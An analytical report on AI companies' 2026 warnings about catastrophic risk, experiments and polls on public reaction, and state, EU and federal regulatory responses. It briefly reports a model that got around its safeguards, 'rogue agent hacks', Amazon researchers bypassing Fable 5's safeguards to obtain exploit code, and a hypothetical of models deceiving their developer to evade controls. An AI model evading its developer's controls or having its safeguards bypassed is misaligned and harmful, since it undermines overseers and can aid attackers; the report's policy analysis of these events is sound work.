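| Support rules that bind it | Backed three state transparency laws, but drafted a weak federal power to block models | Called for outside audits, but tried to weaken or defeat bills requiring them, according to Bores |
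| Accept losses before its rivals do | Delayed its next model until at least January | Delayed training in September after a model got around its safeguards |
| Keep promises that become expensive | Dropped its unconditional safety commitment | Reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival does |
| Warn as strongly in private as in public | Gave METR a higher estimate of its research speed-up than it gave the public | Pressed the EU for lighter rules, as Time reported in 2023, while Altman called for regulation |

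The delays are the best evidence of sincerity at either company. Anthropic's looks more voluntary, because Amodei said no security incident had prompted it, whereas OpenAI acted after one. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic too had paused some training around the start of September, so neither company was acting at a calm time. Outsiders also can't tell how much the companies gave up by delaying. A company that was short of computing power, or had planned to start in January anyway, would lose very little.

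The broken and conditional promises count against both. They suggest that the companies' concern for safety gives way when safety becomes expensive enough, as Karpf predicts. They don't show whether the companies stopped believing in the danger or decided they could not afford to act alone.

If Anthropic exaggerated danger to attract investors, its public claims should be more alarming than its private ones. But its private claims about the speed of its research were more alarming than its public ones, and Mowshowitz thought its prospectus also played down the danger. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI models at Anthropic, said in September that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Senior staff know more, but they usually own more shares too. This evidence counts against simple exaggeration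 and fits better with a company that talks about danger in general but becomes more careful when a specific admission could bring regulation or lawsuits.

Timing doesn't show whether Amodei was responding to evidence or promoting his company. His September essay came after the Hugging Face breach, which fits the first explanation, but also two months before Anthropic sold shares, which fits the second. Google DeepMind offers a partial comparison, because its parent company has been publicly traded since 2004 and had no listing to promote. Yet DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published proposals remarkably similar to Altman's and Amodei's within the same five weeks, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July. The plan to go public is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although Google could gain in other ways from rules that smaller rivals find hard to meet.

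Anthropic's revised bill will be a better test of its motives than another essay. Keeping the word "imminent" and the limits on state laws would suggest that the company wants protection from rules. It would more likely be seeking protection from catastrophe if the bill let the government block any model, including Anthropic's own, because of a small but well-supported chance of an enormous loss. OpenAI will face a similar test whenever a state legislature votes on mandatory audits.

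## Does talk of danger make people want government action?

Talk of danger makes people somewhat more supportive of government action, but in experiments it changes their beliefs about AI several times as much as it changes their support for regulation. About two thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, and 60 percent already did in December 2025. Far fewer rank AI among the most important issues, although their share tripled over those ten months.

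### Four theories of public alarm

From the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, and found that dread and unfamiliarity explained much of the variation in the ratings. A hazard arouses dread if it seems uncontrollable, could kill many people at once and threatens people who did not choose it. It seems unfamiliar if it is new, invisible or slow to show its effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted it regulated. In one study, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings followed the expected number of deaths more closely, ranked it 20th. An AI catastrophe would score highly on both dread and unfamiliarity, so people who picture one should want strict rules even if they think it unlikely.

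The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people focus on how bad it would be and neglect how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 at a 1 percent chance and only $10 at 99 percent. If people react to AI warnings as they do to the shock, a p(doom) of 1 percent should alarm them almost as much as one of 50 percent.

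Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran had already described how public alarm can reinforce itself. People often judge how common a danger is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A vivid case gets people talking, the talk makes the danger seem more likely, and doubters keep quiet for fear of looking callous. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade, and pointed out that campaigners can start one deliberately. One of their main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old chemical dump. Scientists disagreed about how much harm the dump had done, but the alarm there in 1978 helped bring about a national law on toxic waste two years later. If Kuran and Sunstein are right, demand for government action on AI should rise suddenly after memorable events.

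Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency powers or a ban. In the theory that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde published in 1998, securitisation succeeds only if the audience accepts this presentation. That audience may be a few ministers rather than the public, so opinion polls can test only part of the theory. People can also use the language of survival to argue for opposite policies. Amodei used it to argue for slowing AI down, and Bessent used it to argue that, because of China, America must not slow down.

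### What people do with a warning

The shortest warning researchers have tested is a single sentence. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), randomly assigning them to four groups. One group read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). Another read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). A third read both sentences, and the fourth read neither.

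Everyone then answered questions about developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, which the researchers combined into a scale of support from 0 to 4. Support averaged 2.41 after the warning, 2.59 after the praise and 2.50 after neither. Neither message clearly changed support compared with no message. The difference between the warning and the praise was small, though too large to attribute to chance. A random person who had read the praise would be more supportive than a random person who had read the warning only about 55% of the time. Pictures made a difference when they matched the words. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the warning with images of killer machines from films, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the praise with images of Siri and Alexa.

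The Charles Koch Foundation, which usually supports free-market causes, paid for the study. Obozintsev had earlier tested the same two frames on students and found almost no effect.

Longer messages have larger effects. In a May 2024 study funded by the researchers' university, about 3,000 Americans read either a mock news article of just over 400 words about AI's risks, a similar article about its benefits, or, as a control, only a definition of AI. The article about risks lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The article about benefits raised expectations but had no clear effect on views of regulation.

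This experiment has two weaknesses as a test of warnings about catastrophe. The article dealt mostly with everyday risks, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write well. The researchers also dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so it may have kept more impatient people than the groups that did.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), funded by a Canadian research council, found a similar pattern among 2,142 Americans. People who read about AI's energy use rated its effect on the environment 29.4 points lower than the control group did, on a scale from −100 to 100. Their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies was 5.4 points higher, but the evidence for that increase is fairly weak. The researchers had predicted its direction,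 so they used a one-sided test, which gave a 2.7 percent chance of an increase at least that large if the text had no effect. The more usual two-sided test would have given about 5.4 percent, just above the customary 5 percent limit.

In both experiments, beliefs moved by 13 to 15 percent of the length of the scale, and support for regulation moved by about 3 percent. Support probably moved less partly because many people already favored regulation. In the environmental experiment, the control group's average support was 41.65 on the same scale from −100 to 100. People can also come to think worse of AI without believing the government would handle it well.

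Brodeur and colleagues attributed some of their texts to a scientist and others to a journalist, and the choice of messenger made hardly any difference. Neither messenger had anything to sell, so this result doesn't show how people respond to a warning from the company that makes the product.

### Extinction finishes last

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want the public to act on AI. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they set out to find which warnings would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

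Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well and had the most consistent results. Messages about extinction ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why the risk of extinction fails to move people: reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. They also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. That timing fits Kuran and Sunstein's account, in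 which one vivid case moves people more than years of general warnings.

The experiment compared messages with each other and had no control group, so it can't show that warnings of extinction don't persuade people. Suppose 5 percent of people would write to their representative without any message, 9 percent after reading about jobs and 7 percent after reading about extinction. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message even though it had persuaded some people to write.

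Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say on a theme. One unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that made a user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, that theme would have scored in the middle. Better writing might have raised the score for extinction too, though probably not above the score for jobs.

Ranking first does not guarantee political action either. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The Seismic Foundation, where two of the four writers work, wants to mobilise the public about AI, so it has a reason to look for an effective message but no obvious reason to prefer one about jobs to one about extinction.

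### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics such as Heidy Khlaaf complain that talk of future catastrophes draws attention away from harm that AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether such talk has this effect on individuals, using three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines, each with a short text, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

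The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But people did not become consistently less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the first experiment, they thought AI was slightly more capable of causing those too. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

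One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, headlines about catastrophe lowered people's estimates of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment, and it just missed significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The correction was necessary because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects existed, 69 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, would have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one.

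This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed capacity for worry. It is weaker evidence about legislatures and newsrooms, which do have limited time and space. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would let the government block a model only to prevent a large disaster, is closer to what critics have in mind. No survey experiment could show whether talk of extinction made such a bill more likely.

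### Belief, support and action

These experiments seem to disagree partly because they measured different things.

| Message | Participants | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence about the end of humanity | 1,936 | Support for AI | No clear change from no message |
| An article on mostly everyday risks | About 3,000 | Beliefs and the importance of regulation | Large change in beliefs, small change on regulation |
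| Five headlines about catastrophe | 10,800 | Beliefs about several kinds of harm | More belief in catastrophe, no consistent distraction |
| A short text on energy use | 2,142 | Beliefs, support for regulation and plans to use AI | Large change in beliefs, small change on regulation |
| 18 campaign messages | 1,063 | Which message is most likely to lead to action | Jobs and children did well, extinction came last |

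Hoes and Gilardi found that a warning of extinction makes catastrophe seem more possible, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that people think other messages would do more to make them act. Both findings could be right, because a warning can make people see more danger without being the message most likely to make them act. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants whether they would support AI policies or sign a petition. The answers could have linked the two findings, but they are not in the main text of the article.

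None of these results shows what people did afterwards. Saying that a message would make you contact your representative is much easier than doing so. The experiments also mostly measured opinions straight after a single message, whereas people in 2026 heard warnings for months and also heard politicians and investors dismiss them. In the study by Bingaman and colleagues, people who read both the warning and the praise scored 2.55, close to the 2.50 for people who read neither. Repeated warnings could have a larger effect than one article, but a public argument could cancel much of that effect.

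### Trust and perceived risk

Outside experiments, people who think AI is dangerous are much more likely to want restrictions. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a summer 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. They measured perceived risk with four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Among people of similar age, income, politics and levels of trust, each standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) of higher perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI down and 0.59 more for banning certain advanced forms of AI.

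The experiments suggest that a campaign that raises perceived risk will raise support for restrictions by less than the survey correlation implies. On the survey's seven-point scales, people who scored one point higher on perceived risk scored about 0.47 points higher on support for slowing AI down. In the experiment with news articles, each point of change in beliefs came with about 0.26 points of change in support for regulation, and in the environmental experiment with about 0.19. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the correlation has another cause. For example, dislike of AI might lead someone both to call it dangerous and to want it banned.

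Trust matters too, though less. Support for slowing AI down was lower among people who trusted AI companies and higher among people with more trust in government. Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the measure may mostly reflect confidence that regulation would work. An older survey of 2,000 Americans, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found that trust in the organisations that would develop and manage AI did not predict support for developing it. The results may differ because supporting AI development is not the same as opposing regulation.

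According to Gallup (2026), 27 percent of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. But people who distrust companies don't necessarily trust politicians. In a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). People who hear a warning may therefore decide that somebody should act without believing that the government can.

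Familiarity seems to reduce fear of AI, as Slovic's work would suggest, but it barely reduces support for regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 26 percent of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 58 percent of people who used it rarely or never. Anxious people may also avoid AI, so using it may not be what makes frequent users less anxious. Yet 62 percent of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66 percent of Americans overall.

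### How much the question matters

The alternatives a pollster offers can greatly change how much support for regulation a poll finds. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 percent, for testing the most capable models on national security grounds, to 78 percent, for mandatory safety standards when the only alternative was no regulation.

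The poll's results on bans vary even more:

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% for standards |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
| A local data centre with safeguards or a ban on it | 47% to 38% for the data centre |

From this table, a campaigner could claim that 63 percent of voters want a ban, and an AI company could claim that only 21 percent do. Both figures come from the same people on the same two days. In another question, 57 percent chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was to let it operate under no AI-specific rules. The ban was worded the same way as in the table's last row, so the 19-point difference comes entirely from the alternative offered.

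Voters preferred some rules to none in every pairing, and most preferred ordinary safety standards to a ban. This counts against the strongest version of securitisation, in which fear of a threat to survival makes people accept exceptional measures. Framing the issue around national security did not increase support either. That wording came last of the eight, though the question also proposed a different policy.

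The institute's highest figures come from asking people whether they agree with a statement. For example, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and few would object to an off switch if they heard nothing about its drawbacks. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to how they would judge a particular law.

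The sponsor's politics can't explain the majority for regulation. Navigator Research, which advises progressives on how to present their policies, found in October that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, including 74 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of independents. A few weeks earlier, Rasmussen Reports, whose results usually favour Republicans, found that nearly two thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*). The University of Southern California also found a majority for more regulation (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

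### Wide support, weak demand

A politician who ignores a popular policy loses votes only if people care about it enough. When Navigator asked Americans in October to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21 percent chose AI, while 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living, 44 percent jobs and the economy, and 41 percent health care. Gallup's survey before the midterm elections found much the same order at the top. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the war with Iran as voters' main priorities.

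Even people who expect a catastrophe seldom treat it as a political priority. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). It found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Since 25 percent of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, only about 2 percent expected extinction and put AI in their top two. So about 7 percent of the people who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with about 5 percent of everybody else. These shares are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to whether voters prioritized AI.

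This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Slovic's or Sunstein's theory, in which dread should lead people to demand action. Perhaps many respondents called extinction likely without much thought, since their answer had no consequences for them. Others may think extinction is too far off to worry them as much as this month's rent, or doubt that any politician could prevent it. Asking people how soon they expect extinction, and whether a law could stop it, would help to separate these explanations.

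Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that institutions and well-connected groups have most of the influence over policy when few voters rank an issue highly. When demand is weak, wide support makes it easier for a legislator to vote for an AI law, but it puts little pressure on a legislator who is reluctant to do so or who weakens the law after lobbying by a company. The broad agreement between the parties' supporters may even reduce the pressure, because neither party can easily use regulation to win over the other's voters.

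### Before and after the warnings of 2026

Concern about AI was rising before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 30, a week earlier, described Americans' views as souring. In its surveys, the share of employed adults who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete rose from 21 percent in April 2025 to 30 percent. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024. Worry about jobs was therefore growing regardless of what companies said about hackers and extinction.

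Navigator asked about priorities repeatedly during this period:

| Date of survey | Americans who put AI among their top five issues |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

The share rose only 4 points in the eight months that included the announcement of Mythos and the first reports of the Hugging Face breach. It then rose 10 points in the two months when Coxon resigned, Hubinger gave his odds of extinction and Amodei called for slower development. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone would almost never produce a 10-point rise.

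This is the best evidence that the warnings increased public demand for action, but it is far from proof. Cyberattacks, school bans on AI, disputes over data centres and an election campaign also put AI in the news that autumn. Kuran and Sunstein would expect a cascade to produce a sudden jump, but the same jump would happen if people had learned something important and changed their minds for good reasons. If the share falls back in 2027 without any improvement in safety, a cascade will look more likely.

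The warnings seem to have changed people's priorities more than their opinions. Between December and October, the share of Americans who put AI in their top five priorities tripled, while the share who wanted more regulation rose only from 60 to 66 percent. People who already favoured regulation may have started to care about it more. That would matter politically, but researchers would mostly miss it if they asked only whether people supported regulation.

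Comparing different pollsters' results can suggest trends that don't exist. In May, 71 percent of Americans told The Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In mid-September, half of voters gave that answer in a poll that Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development*. Less than two weeks later, the Associated Press and NORC put the figure at 64 percent of adults. Differences in the wording and in who took part are a much more plausible explanation for these changes than a sharp fall in alarm over the summer followed by a sharp rise within two weeks. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) identified a lack of high-quality surveys that track opinion over time as one of the main gaps in this research. This lack makes it hard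 to measure the effect of any particular warning.

In October, Navigator also asked people for their top two concerns about AI. Safety and security came first with 44 percent, ahead of the economy and effects on society, each with 35 percent. The safety option covered scams and cyberattacks as well as dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, so the result doesn't show whether catastrophic danger had overtaken jobs as a concern since the message test a year earlier.

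### Do numbers persuade better than words?

None of these experiments compared a warning that contains a probability with the same warning in words, so they can't show whether Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" moved people more than "AI could kill all humans" would have alone. Research on other dangers suggests that the choice between numbers and words matters.

When a warning is given only in words, readers have to supply their own probability, as they do with Anthropic's risk grades. The United Nations' climate panel uses "very likely" for a chance of more than 90 percent. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues tested the panel's phrases in 24 countries. Readers typically took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability, but they came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers were printed beside the words.

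The way a probability is written can also affect how people respond to it. In 2000 Slovic and two colleagues asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether they would discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Of the clinicians, 21 percent refused when told that patients like him had a 20 percent chance of becoming violent, and 41 percent refused when told that 20 out of every 100 such patients would become violent. The second wording probably made the clinicians imagine actual violent people. In a warning about AI, "one in ten" might likewise alarm people more than "10 percent".

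Researchers could also test Sunstein's theory by giving one group a warning with a 10 percent chance of extinction, another the same warning with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, and a third the warning with no number. They could then ask all three groups about a specific law and how much they would pay for it. If people neglect probability, the first two groups should give similar answers. The study would have to be large because messages have had such small effects on support for regulation. It would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups.

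## What have governments done in response to the warnings?

California and the European Union require developers to assess the catastrophic risks of their models, and New York will from January 2027. Developers make the estimates in all three places, and only the EU can order a company to withdraw a model because it disagrees with the company's estimate. The US federal government has no comparable law, but in June 2026 it restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI without publishing its evidence. Three months later, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Federal officials acted more out of fear of cyberattacks and China than in response to public opinion or talk of extinction.

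The measures differ most in who estimates the danger and who can overrule the estimate:

| Measure | Estimate required | Who makes it | Who can reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | An assessment against thresholds that the developer sets | The developer | Nobody directly, though the state can seek fines for misleading statements |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | The developer | Much the same, but a regulator can add rules |
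| EU Code of Practice | Probability and severity, in numbers or words | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The European Commission |
| Federal executive order of June 2026 | A classified test of hacking ability | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Developers, by not taking part |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | None for individual models | Congress, once, for a whole class of systems | A later Congress |

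### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill stricter than SB 53 in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 was an attempt to put this advice into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

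The law's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
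- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The definition puts figures on the damage but not on its probability. It leaves out harm spread across many incidents. If criminals used a model for 1,000 attacks that cost $5 million each, the total would be $5 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. It also doesn't cover a cyberattack that a person closely directs, however large, unless the model escapes control.

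One exclusion works as a baseline for uplift. Developers need not count information that people could find in much the same form from sources other than foundation models, the general-purpose models on which AI products are built. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers on the grounds that a rival's model gives them too, which guards against risk creep.

Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risk from models they use internally. These summaries cover risks that testing public models can't measure, but they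 are confidential.

State officials cannot replace a developer's estimate with their own under these provisions. They can act if a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. A company that honestly underestimates a danger may therefore not have broken any rule. The law also lets companies redact trade secrets, but they must describe their reasons and keep the full text for five years.

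Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The term is narrow. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would make the initial judgment about whether the breach met that test.

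### New York

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by barring developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have let a court second-guess a developer's estimate of the risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and on March 27, 2026, she signed a final version that mostly follows California's law.

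The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties.

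New York kept one advantage over California, a new office in its Department of Financial Services that will have the power to write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office could ask for more detailed assessments, but nobody will know how ambitious it is until the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but must still comply with the Act.

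Developers that sign the Code promise to work out how a model could lead to each risk's harm, then estimate the harm's probability and severity. The estimate may be a number, a score or a description. They must also write down criteria for accepting a risk, including measurable tiers of danger and a safety margin, and may go ahead only if the risk meets those criteria.

The safety margin can decide whether a model is released. Suppose a developer will accept a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that its model enables a mass killing, and its best estimate is 1 in 5,000. The model passes on that estimate alone, but if the estimate could be ten times too low, the true chance might be 1 in 500, and a margin wide enough to cover that doubt would stop the release. The developer proposes both the limit and the margin, so a company that wants to release a model has a reason to propose a high limit and a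 narrow margin.

The European Commission can challenge those choices, because companies that sign the Code send it their frameworks and a report on each model. Since August 2, 2026, the Act's timetable has allowed the Commission to fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission does not approve models in advance.

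OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the Californian and European requirements. The framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, two risks that are not among the categories OpenAI tracks under its own Preparedness Framework.

### The executive order

Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025, and took more than 16 months to issue a full order of his own. On May 21, 2026, he called off a widely expected version (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer's other partners got it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed on June 2 allows 30 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

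The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the NSA's director decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then offer the government early access to these models and work with it to choose the first outside users. Much of the rest of the order concerns defence, including a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate on fixing software flaws. The order does not deal with biological weapons or models that escape control, and it rules out using its provisions to create mandatory licensing.

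The tests are classified, so outsiders may never learn what the threshold is. Agencies had 60 days to design the tests, but officials intervened twice before that deadline.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that it had told the government about the plan several times and heard no objection. On June 11 Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report describing how its researchers had got around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

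On June 12, after officials failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The government had not published the order, so the public learned this three days later from Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

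The legal basis was shaky. Lutnick relied mainly on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies. But the department had said in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill before Congress would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also reports that one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick that the action raised questions for the whole industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

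Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass added no uplift. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the flaws, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

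Fortune (2026) reported that officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. They could have had a better reason than the flaws in the report, since a small hole in a filter may be a sign of larger ones. To weigh that, they would have needed to estimate how likely a larger hole was and what an attacker could do with it. If they did, they did not release the estimate with the order. A source familiar with their thinking instead criticized Anthropic's "lack of seriousness", a complaint about the company's attitude more than about the model.

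On June 26 the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also agreed to report malicious activity to the government and work with it on future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

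### The request to OpenAI

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI, without using any legal power, to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The offices cited security concerns and wanted time to build a testing framework.

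It is debatable how voluntary this was. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told his staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". Lutnick also called Altman to warn him against a public release without approval, according to sources cited by Tom's Hardware. OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9, after further government tests and meetings. Shortly before the release, a White House official denied that the government had cleared it, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

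The official was right about the law, since the June order bars mandatory preclearance. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products, and one person familiar with the episode called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Under it, companies have no published standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a regular process, and Axios reported in July that officials privately admitted they could not leave the industry entirely alone.

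### "A HOAX"

On September 14, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump posted that the idea of AI seizing control of the world and wiping out humanity "is a HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In the same posts, he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

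The summer's interventions concerned hacking, and Trump could consistently believe that people might misuse a model for hacking and that AI will never take over the world. The interventions are harder to reconcile with his claim that AI needs no controls beyond himself, unless he means that the president should decide each case personally. His officials had worked roughly that way in June.

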